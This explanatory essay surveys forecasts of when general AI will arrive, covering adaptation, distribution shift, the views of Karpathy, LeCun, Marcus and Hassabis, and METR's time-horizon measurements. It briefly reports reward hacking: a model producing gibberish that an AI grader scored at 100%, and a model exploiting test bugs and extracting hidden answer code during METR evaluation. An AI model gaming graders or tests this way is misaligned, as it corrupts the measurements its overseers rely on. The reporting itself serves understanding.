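# When general AI will arrive, and whether adapting to any conditions is what holds it back

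## The argument and the terms it uses

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do, or learn to do, the range of tasks that people can. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does only the job it was built for. In the 1990s only a small group of researchers worked on general AI. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes one of them, Ben Goertzel, who recalls that people thought anyone who talked about building thinking machines was "a nutcase". The largest AI companies now each have a definition of AGI, and in September 2026 OpenAI suggested that its model Astra might already qualify or come close. Other forecasters don't expect AGI until the middle of the century or later.

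One common reason for expecting a long wait concerns adaptation. The world keeps producing situations that no engineer foresaw and no training data contained, and people mostly muddle through them. AI systems do so less reliably. The best-known attempt to make a machine cope with the open world is the driverless car, and it has taken decades. A system that must cope with everything people cope with, roads included, should take longer still. In five steps:

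1. General AI must cope with conditions nobody prepared it for.
2. Today's systems do well mainly where their training covered the conditions.
3. Closing that gap needs new research or long engineering.
4. Driving, a narrower task, has taken decades and is unfinished.
5. So general AI is a decade or more away.

Step 1 is an old idea in the field. The CRA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a research agenda from the US computing community, contrasts ordinary software, which works because programmers anticipate the conditions it will meet, with AI systems, which have to learn for themselves and adapt. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing for this ability by sending a machine into a random kitchen to see whether it can make a cup of coffee.

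Two lists of what AI lacks are relevant to step 3. In 2021, Stanford's AI100 panel named learning continually, across many domains and without extensive retraining, as one of three abilities that would make systems more general. Five years later, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, still listed continual learning among the unsolved problems, along with memory and consistent reasoning, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

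Steps 4 and 5 draw most on the work of the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks (2019) argued that a general AI with human abilities should be able to drive, so the arrival of cars that can drive anywhere sets a lower bound on the arrival of general AI. He thought it was "a very low bound". He relied for the date on Chris Urmson, the former leader of Google's self-driving project, who expected driverless cars to spread over "30 to 50 years". In a reply to a reader, Brooks explained that if A includes everything in B, A will take at least as long as B.

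In that form the argument does not use steps 1 to 3. It holds whatever the reason for the delay in driving, and Brooks told another reader that he had not claimed a lack of general AI was holding the cars back. Steps 1 to 3 add a cause for the delay, which lets someone apply the lesson from cars to systems that don't drive. The lower bound alone does not allow that.

### Doing tasks and learning them

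The words "able to do, or learn to do" cover two different abilities. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI along two axes. (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv are the other two authors.) The first axis separates AI that can do tasks out of the box from AI that can learn to do them. The second is the scope of the tasks, for which they list four options:

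- anything at all
- anything important
- anything humans can do
- anything important that humans can do

The term therefore has eight possible meanings, and people use several of them. OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition based on doing, with important human tasks as its scope. An older essay, The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence*, defines general intelligence as the ability to learn anything in principle, which is the widest possible scope. It also concedes that such flexibility can limit performance at a single task, since IBM's Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if it had also needed to learn language and direct air traffic.

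Suppose one translation system handles 200 languages because its training included all of them, while another handles ten but can learn an eleventh from a grammar book and a week of conversation. The first system easily does better on any list of today's languages, but the second may do better on a language that is new to both.

Step 1 is about the second kind of system and its adaptability, meaning its ability to become competent in conditions it was not ready for. Adaptability is judged by how much time, how much data or how many attempts the system needs. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as a practical advantage because researchers can measure speed of adaptation, whereas testing whether a system can do everything needs a list of tasks that never stops growing. As Fletcher and Khan (2026) summarise in *Pathways to AGI*, the AI researcher François Chollet also objects to scoring performance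 alone, because developers can get a high score on known tasks with enough data, and the score is then little guide to how the system would handle unknown ones.

Many forecasts nevertheless use definitions about doing. A system might satisfy one of those through sheer breadth of training, without adapting quickly to anything.

### Distribution shift and the long tail

Machine-learning systems learn patterns from examples, and the standard theory assumes that later cases come from the same source. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. For example, a program that predicts journey times from several years of ordinary traffic goes wrong on the afternoon when a crash closes the main bridge. The cases listed in the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) include traffic models that fail during incidents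 and medical models that perform worse at a hospital other than the one that supplied their data.

Researchers distinguish several kinds of shift. In covariate shift, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) treats as one of the two main types, the inputs change. For example, rush-hour traffic may be heavier than any in the program's records, while the link between traffic and delay stays the same. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines concept shift as a change in that link. When the bridge is shut, the same number of cars at the same hour produces a different delay, so more records of ordinary days would not help much.

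A line of algebra makes the point general. Write P for the distribution of cases in training, Q for the distribution in use, and R for the average error of a model f. Then

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)]

Collecting more examples from P can reduce the first term, but it guarantees nothing about the bracket, which is the error added by the shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep-learning theory, states that low error in training conditions does not always imply low error in new ones. Some relation has to hold between the old conditions and the new. A model can behave perfectly on everything its training covered while its behaviour elsewhere remains unconstrained.

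This is the theoretical support for step 2 and the reason the step includes the word "mainly". Developers train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, on very broad data, which puts many more conditions inside P and often improves performance on new ones. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* says that these models can "occasionally" make unacceptable errors under distribution shift, which is a milder criticism than the traffic program would deserve.

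The long tail is a related difficulty, but it does not require the world to change. It consists of the very many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Google says that 15% of the searches it sees every day are new. People run billions of searches a day, so hundreds of millions of them have no precedent, even though hardly any single one will matter to anybody but the person typing. (Plenty are presumably new wordings of old questions. A new case need not be a hard one.)

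The arithmetic of the tail also suggests why step 3 allows for long engineering as well as new research. If there are 10,000 different oddities on the road and each turns up once in 100,000 trips, a driver will meet one about once in every ten trips. An engineer who finds and fixes one of them has removed one ten-thousandth of the problem. A Tesla enthusiast once offered Brooks a ride to show him how far the technology had come. Brooks answered that he had followed it since 1987, when he heard the first announcement of autonomous motorway driving, and that "average case performance does not include edge case performance". He said the edge cases were what delayed deployment.

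### How to read a forecast

A forecast of when general AI will arrive is a spread of probability over many years, but headlines tend to include only one number from it. This is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that general AI will have arrived. Someone whose median is 2040 thinks it is as likely to arrive after 2040 as before, and may give 2040 itself only a few percent.

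The mode is the single most likely year, and it often falls earlier than the median because the possible dates extend far into the future but not into the past. Several newspapers confused the two when reporting on *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explained on a podcast, AXRP's *50* (2026), that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was close to the scenario's dates when the writing began and had moved later by publication, but that the team still regarded 2027 as at or near the most likely year. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The newspapers later compared the old mode with newer medians and reported the difference as a delay, a mistake that the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) tries to correct. Kokotajlo's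 median did move from 2028 to December 2030, but counting from 2027 makes the change look about a year longer than it was.

Some forecasts are conditional, which means they hold only if something else is true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 with a median of 2050 among AI experts. The experts gave that year on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100 at all, to which the median expert gave 80%. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough overall probability, only rough because they are medians of separate questions:

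| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

So these experts as a group give general AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2050 and 2065, later than the date in the headline.

Other conditions concern policy. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best humans and have no AI. Their previous forecast, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. In the November post they also call for a pause. If there were one, 2027 could pass without the milestone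 and the November forecast would not have failed.

Every forecast also comes with a definition of general AI, sometimes in a footnote. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that a commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Small changes of wording can shift a forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites expert surveys with a median of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises a question on the forecasting site Metaculus as both too strict and too loose, because it requires robotic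 skills that a remote worker would never need but leaves out the ability to carry through long projects.

Median forecasts also change. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029, and under three months later he and his co-authors expected it in 2027. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that a group's median can shift without anyone changing their mind, because different people answered. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that experts, superforecasters and he himself had mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Those forecasts were about benchmarks and revenue, though, and nobody can yet do the same for forecasts of when general AI will arrive.

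### Which steps the rival views dispute

Goldfeder and colleagues object to step 1 as stated. They argue that neither humans nor any other system can adapt to everything, so the requirement should be fast adaptation to tasks that matter. They do not dispute that current AI is missing something. They doubt that progress will come from a single architecture that predicts the next word, and they favour systems that build internal models of how the world behaves.

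People who think general AI is already here reject step 2, and without it steps 3 and 5 fail too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared its arrival in 2023 because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that view, reliable competence in every new situation is a matter of a system's level of ability and has little to do with whether it is general.

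Hassabis accepts the requirement and most of the diagnosis. Kanchwala (2026) reports, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, that by AGI he means a system with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Tom's Guide reports that he considers continual learning and better memory essential to it. He still expects it in 2028 or 2029, so he disagrees with the length of time in step 3, and therefore with step 5. Lifland and colleagues dispute the same step for a different reason. They argue that AI now speeds up AI research, so past rates of progress would understate future ones.

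Step 4 depends on what counts as a finished self-driving car. Companies now run taxis with nobody at the wheel, but only in areas and conditions they have chosen. One reader of Brooks pointed to interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and said the 30 to 50 years applied to their gradual spread. Brooks replied that such deployments would not be Level 5, the engineers' term for a car that can travel on any road at any time without human help. Brooks's lower bound also applies only to a general AI that must be able to drive. The Forecasting Research Institute left physical work out of its definition, so a system could meet it without ever driving a car.

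## The case that general AI is a decade or more away

Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, where he worked on self-driving for five years. In 2025, people in the industry were talking about "the year of agents" (agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by themselves). Karpathy answered that it would be the decade of agents. In the October interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what would take so long.

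### What Karpathy found missing

Karpathy told Patel to think of an agent as an employee or an intern, and to ask when he would give it work that he now gives to a person. Karpathy thought nobody would do so in 2025, because the agents "just don't work". In his view, they weren't intelligent enough, handled anything other than text poorly, and couldn't use a computer properly. They also had no continual learning, so a user couldn't tell them something once and expect them to remember it.

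He used a comparison with sleep to explain language models' lack of continual learning. A model's weights, the numbers that training sets, hold something like a hazy memory of a book read a year ago. The text in its current input is more like working memory, which the model can consult directly. People seem to move part of each day's working memory into long-term memory overnight. Language models have no such step, so they begin every session from the same state and lose the corrections they received in earlier ones, which makes them less useful for jobs that people learn through feedback.

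Willison (2025), a programmer, had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before. He pointed out that Karpathy was using a stricter definition of "agent" than he was. Coding agents that run software tools in a loop already existed and worked well, but Willison agreed that an agent able to replace a person was not coming that year.

Karpathy's "decade" was an answer about agents, but the headlines were about AGI. Fortune (2025) reported him as saying that AGI was at least a decade away. Agents and AGI are close by his definitions. He defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better, and he calls it a major concession that people now leave out physical work. An agent that could do any desk job would meet this narrower definition. After the interview, he added that ten years was a very bullish forecast for AGI.

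Karpathy's best evidence came from nanochat, a program he had just written. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code build a small imitation of ChatGPT from start to finish, and coding agents had been little help with it. Training runs on eight chips at once, and the chips have to combine their results at each step. Programmers normally use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine, and the models kept suggesting the standard one. They also added safeguards he didn't want and called outdated functions. They did well on routine code, and they helped him rewrite one part in Rust, a language that was fairly new to him but has plenty of public examples.

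Patel objected that the techniques in nanochat were presumably all in published papers. Karpathy replied that the models had partly learned them but could not fit them to the assumptions of this particular program. So the failure came more from poor adaptation than from missing knowledge. He even thought the models had too much knowledge. He said agents are bad at "going off the data manifold of what exists on the internet", or leaving the region their training data covers, and suspected they would do better with less memory to fall back on. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, had also seen models make the same mistake over and over, but he argued against reducing their knowledge, because an equally clever person who knew far less would be worse at most things.

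Karpathy also tells a story about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. When there is no answer key, developers sometimes use a second language model to grade the attempts. In one case the grades suddenly rose to 100%. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the grader gave full marks because no such string had appeared in its training. Developers can add that string to the training data with a grade of zero, but the new grader will make similar mistakes on other strings. Karpathy thought these mistakes would probably become harder to find after several rounds of retraining, but he wasn't sure.

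### Marcus and the limits of training data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that this weakness is inherent to machine learning. In his August 2023 essay *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, he quotes at length from an interview he gave in 2016 and says nearly every word still applies. He said in the interview that how well a learned system performs depends on how closely the cases it meets resemble those it trained on. A person who has seen few parades can still work out that a street full of people means stopping for a while, but a car's software may have no similar case in its training to draw on.

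Marcus adds that more complicated domains contain more outliers, and that nobody can list them beforehand. Less than a week after California regulators let two companies run driverless cars across San Francisco at all hours, one of the cars got stuck in concrete. He expects the same trouble in medicine, household robots and virtual assistants, and compares the cars' dependence on data with that of language models.

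Few researchers would dispute that a system performs better in situations that resemble its training data. Marcus's bolder claim is that more data will not close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar situations, and that the field needs a different technology that can reason about unfamiliar things. His examples support this claim less well. He concedes that rain and snow, which troubled self-driving cars in 2016, had become less of a problem by 2023. Engineers had evidently dealt with some of the rare situations, but a rarer one, involving concrete, then caused trouble. To tell whether engineers were catching up, we would need to know the rate of new surprises per mile, which can't be calculated from a collection of incidents.

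The claim is harder to test on language models, because their training data is so broad that outsiders can seldom tell what it leaves out. With nanochat, though, Karpathy knew exactly where his code departed from usual practice, and the models failed in those places.

### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun's objection to language models is that they learn to predict the next word. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers them a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. A world model is an internal representation that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. LeCun still held this view in September 2026, when he said in Paris that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

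He made the case again in Seoul in October. He argued that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because those sequences are predictable, but that most of what happens in the physical world is much less so. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), his evidence was that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

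His proposed design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of what comes next and leaves out most of the detail. For example, a system can predict that a tree will still be there in a minute, which is enough for a driver, even though no system can predict how every leaf will move in the wind.

The teenager, of course, arrives at the first driving lesson with sixteen or so years of experience of moving objects. LeCun would agree, since that experience is what he thinks the machines lack, and he has put numbers on it. In the version that appears in Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which at three bytes each comes to 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, the child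 has taken in about 100 terabytes. (The exact product is 115.)

Bytes of text and bytes of vision are hardly equivalent, though, because one second of sight is nearly identical to the next and text is much less repetitive. Children born blind also develop general intelligence from far less data. So the comparison makes it plausible that a child learns a great deal that nobody has written down, but it does not show that a machine must learn the same things in the same way.

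LeCun's best-known argument is a formula, which he has shown in lectures since 2023. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, and n the number of tokens. If errors are independent and the model can never get back, then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With one error per thousand tokens, an answer of 100 tokens has a 90% chance of being right, and one of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance. At 5,000 tokens, the length of a long report, the chance is below 1%. Halving the error rate only doubles the length of answer a model can produce at a given success rate. On this view, a system that works token by token will always fail at a long enough task.

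Both assumptions are open to challenge. Errors do not fall evenly across a text, because most tokens are nearly certain and a few carry the real decisions. The more important reply is that a model can notice a mistake and correct it. Suppose it repairs 99% of its errors at once. The effective error rate drops from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand:

| Length in tokens | No errors repaired | 99% repaired |
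|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 95% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 37% |

The curve keeps the same shape but moves a hundredfold to the right. If the model can also recover later, the shape changes. Let r be the chance, at each token after a mistake, of getting back on track. The probability of being on track settles at r/(r + e), however long the task runs. With e at one in a thousand and r at one in a hundred, that is about 91%.

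Whether r is above zero depends largely on whether anything exposes the mistake. In early 2026 Karpathy asked an agent to build a dashboard for his home cameras. According to NewsX's *Who is Andrej Karpathy?*, the agent worked for about 30 minutes, ran into errors, looked up solutions and fixed them without him. Software is a favourable case, since a faulty program often stops with an error message. Even so, Karpathy complained that winter that models make a wrong assumption and go on building on it without checking, in a post summarised in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. LeCun's formula is still a fair description of that kind of mistake, but this does not support his general conclusion that the method must fail on long tasks.

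### Where the ten years come from

A system that lacks every ability on these lists could acquire them in two years or in sixty. Patel made much the same point when he asked Karpathy why he expected it to take a decade. Patel could see that continual learning was missing, but had no idea whether it would take 5, 10 or 50 years. Karpathy replied that he had spent about 15 years watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. He said the problems looked solvable but difficult, and that "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

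That answer is honest but offers little evidence, though other parts of the interview give it some support. Karpathy once rebuilt a digit-reading network that LeCun had published in 1989. Using algorithms from the following 33 years, he halved its error rate. To go further, he needed ten times as much data and much longer training. He concluded that data, hardware and algorithms all have to improve together and that none of them accounts for most of the progress. He expects the next ten years to change the field about as much as the last ten did.

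Karpathy also guessed that training methods need "three or four or five more" major advances. He estimated that an earlier advance, turning raw text predictors into conversational assistants, took two to three years. If the new advances came one after another at that pace, they would take 6 to 15 years, though Karpathy doesn't make this calculation himself. His experience of driverless cars, where each gain in reliability took as much work as the one before, also lengthened his estimate.

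thezvi disputes the assumption of a steady pace, arguing that the decade to 2035 should bring far more change than the decade to 2025 because investment has grown enormously and AI already speeds up some AI research. The components also don't all have to improve together. One could keep a single ingredient, such as the architecture, as it was in GPT-3, apply modern methods and budgets to everything else, and see how far that went. A similar objection applies to the estimate of 6 to 15 years, since different teams can work on several advances at once.

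Recent experience only partly supports Karpathy's habit of discounting the industry's predictions. When Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. A small discount on the companies' claims was therefore enough over that period, but 18 months of results can't establish how much to discount a ten-year forecast.

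If LeCun is right, general AI has to wait for world models, and progress in language models gives little indication of when those will work, which might be soon. He also grants that next-word prediction suits code and mathematics, which make up much of AI research, so language models could speed up work on world models even if his argument holds. Marcus relies on driverless cars, which had attracted over $100 billion by 2023 without anyone solving the edge cases. He gives no year for general AI in that essay, whereas Brooks bases one on the spread of driverless cars.

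### Karpathy's change of mind about agents

Within three months of the interview, Karpathy went from writing about 80% of his code by hand, in November 2025, to having agents write 80% of it, in December. The Decoder reports that he told his followers the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". In February he still thought they needed a person for direction, judgement and taste, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. By the autumn of 2026 he had posted that advanced AI could do in weeks what had taken very experienced professionals years, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*.

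He gave no new date for AGI. But one of his reasons for a long wait had been that agents were poor at unfamiliar code and would therefore do little to speed up AI research, and that reason has lost much of its force. (A camera dashboard is a more ordinary program than nanochat, so it hasn't lost all of it.)

The same post describes very uneven progress. A small group of specialists feels "the vertigo of the curve going vertical", while most professionals see only a modest benefit. Patel had found this unevenness puzzling a year earlier, when a technology that was supposed to be general earned most of its revenue from developers using it to code. A friend of his had tried worked examples, extra training and retrieval to get models to write good flashcards, a text-only task, and was never satisfied. Karpathy attributed the difference to code being highly structured and to programmers already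 having tools that showed exactly what an agent had changed, while nobody had built the equivalent for slides.

People who still expect a long wait now tend to base their case on this unevenness. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that they can accept an AI that outperforms human AI researchers and still deny that AI will soon after match the top experts in every field. Progress in other fields may depend on collecting data there, which takes time however fast AI research goes. He finds such a bottleneck plausible, though he says he hasn't thought about it enough to enter the debate. Evidence that AI is speeding up work inside an AI company doesn't settle whether other fields will follow quickly, because it comes from the one field without this bottleneck.

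How much data each field would require depends on how quickly the system learns. A system that could learn a profession as fast as a human trainee would need little data, and a superhuman AI researcher might design such a system.

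## The case that general AI is a few years away or already here

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, agrees with Karpathy about much of what AI still lacks, including continual learning. Yet in October 2026 he brought his estimate for AGI forward to 2028 or 2029. So someone can accept that general AI must adapt as people do, and that today's systems don't, and still expect it within a few years.

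### Hassabis's changing estimates

Demis Hassabis has moved his estimate of when general AI will arrive both earlier and later. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, recorded his estimate in January 2025, and Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü* reported a longer one from the middle of that year. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, transcribed what he said at Davos in January 2026 and later at Stanford. Most of the remaining information about his estimates comes from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

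| When | Estimate | Years implied | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | 2028–2030 | Kantrowitz |
| Mid-2025 | perhaps a 50% chance in five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Yeniçağ |
| December 2025 | possibly five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Tom's Guide |
| January 2026 | five to ten years | 2031–2036 | Marcus |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
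| June 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 | Marcus |
| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028–2029 | 澎湃新闻 |

In October he predicted the shortest wait he had given for AGI, but the dates are close to those from January 2025, when he predicted it in three to five years, or 2028 to 2030. Over the following year he pushed his estimate several years later, and then he returned to roughly the original dates.

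Some of this may be a matter of definition. In January 2025 he already wanted a system that could invent scientific hypotheses such as relativity. At Davos a year later he also asked for new genres of art and the physical skill of elite athletes. The reports of his October 2026 interview mention cognitive abilities but no physical ones. A 50% chance within ten years is also a much weaker claim than a very good chance within five. Marcus shares the definition given at Davos, prefers the dates given there, and thinks AGI will not arrive this decade.

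The list of missing abilities has changed less than the predicted dates. In January 2025 Hassabis also mentioned reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and consistency. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* gives a later list that is much the same but adds continuous learning. In the same podcast he called current systems "jagged intelligences", which do some things superbly but fail at elementary ones when the question is worded slightly differently. He says in Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy* that continual learning "has not been cracked yet".

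Hassabis's reasons for expecting these problems to be solved soon are fairly general. Tom's Guide attributes part of his confidence to progress with agents, which he has described as a practice run for AGI. In April he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, and companies can buy more of that. 澎湃新闻 also points to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs, but it is still preparing its first human trial and is weak evidence about general AI. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to get governments and economists to take the technology seriously, which is a reason for some caution about the exact years he gives.

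He does have a demanding test in mind, which Kanchwala calls the Einstein Test. The test is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The training data wouldn't contain the answer, so a pass would be strong evidence of the kind of ability that Karpathy and LeCun find missing.

Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, is more confident than Hassabis. Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 he raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, amid a run of scientific results made with AI. One was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers dating from 1859, by the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is more than 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. By 27 November it had passed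 an MIT specialist's technical checks, though the Clay Mathematics Institute had not recognised the problem as solved. Such a result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only repeat their training data. But a proof checker exposes errors in mathematics at once, and few professions have anything like it.

### METR's time horizon

Hassabis gives no calculation of a date based on the missing abilities. People who do calculate a date often start from the work of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human for the model to still complete it at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

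METR needs tasks that span a huge range of difficulty, because a test that suits an early model is trivial for a recent one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original three sets of tasks, which range from jobs a programmer finishes in seconds to research problems that can take a full working day. METR times human experts on the tasks. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the harder tasks, in which a program has to match payments from different time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and the experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

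The models then attempt the same tasks. As Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains, METR takes each model's average success rate on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. Let t be the human time for a task and h the model's horizon. The curve can then be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50% whatever the value of k. With k at 1, a model whose horizon is one hour would complete two thirds of half-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and a ninth of eight-hour tasks. The hours belong to the human. The model itself may need only minutes.

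Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the main values:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

How fast the horizon doubles depends on which models are counted. METR first estimated a doubling every seven months, which multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year. It added that the horizon might have doubled every three to five months in 2024, though only six models supported that. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share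 of companies' computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. The commentary still takes the current rate as a sign that AGI is about three years away.

The choice between the two rates matters a great deal. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, they give these dates:

| Length of task | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (170 hours) | spring 2028 | early 2027 |
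| A working year (2,000 hours) | mid-2030 | late 2027 |

Even the slower rate leads to year-long software projects well before Karpathy's decade is over.

The starting point is uncertain too. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that staff often estimated how long the long ones take humans instead of measuring it. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR can put an upper limit on a model's horizon only if it has tasks the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Once a model succeeds at nearly everything, a curve with a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one with a horizon of 60. For this reason, METR said in May 2026 only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and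 it calls measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks.

This uncertainty also affects the trend. Over the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6, the central estimates imply a doubling every 3.4 months. If Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time is 4.7 months, and if it was at the top, 2.1 months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally either, but the result still convinced her by March that her forecasts for software were far too conservative. In January she had guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

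Cheating by models has made measurement even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had run with the same standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon therefore depends heavily on how METR detects and counts such attempts. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and harder to measure.

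Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that many people expect the horizon to eventually grow faster than any fixed doubling time. They reason that a system that can plan and correct its errors well enough for a task of several weeks should be able to manage one of several months. This is the opposite of LeCun's argument that errors accumulate.

Success on these tasks may not predict success in ordinary work. Witkin cites METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, the model never has to deal with other agents, resources are seldom tight, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. Lee adds that workplace goals often change halfway through a project and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. In a separate test listed in METR's *Notes* (2026), software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes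 that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic checks. All of these differences concern adaptability. METR writes its tasks so that the model has everything it needs from the start, but much of the difficulty of a job is finding out what the conditions are.

OpenAI's records of its own research show that its agents now complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The task length at which the agents succeed half the time would therefore be somewhere under four hours, while METR's measurements have passed 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the difference is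 growing.

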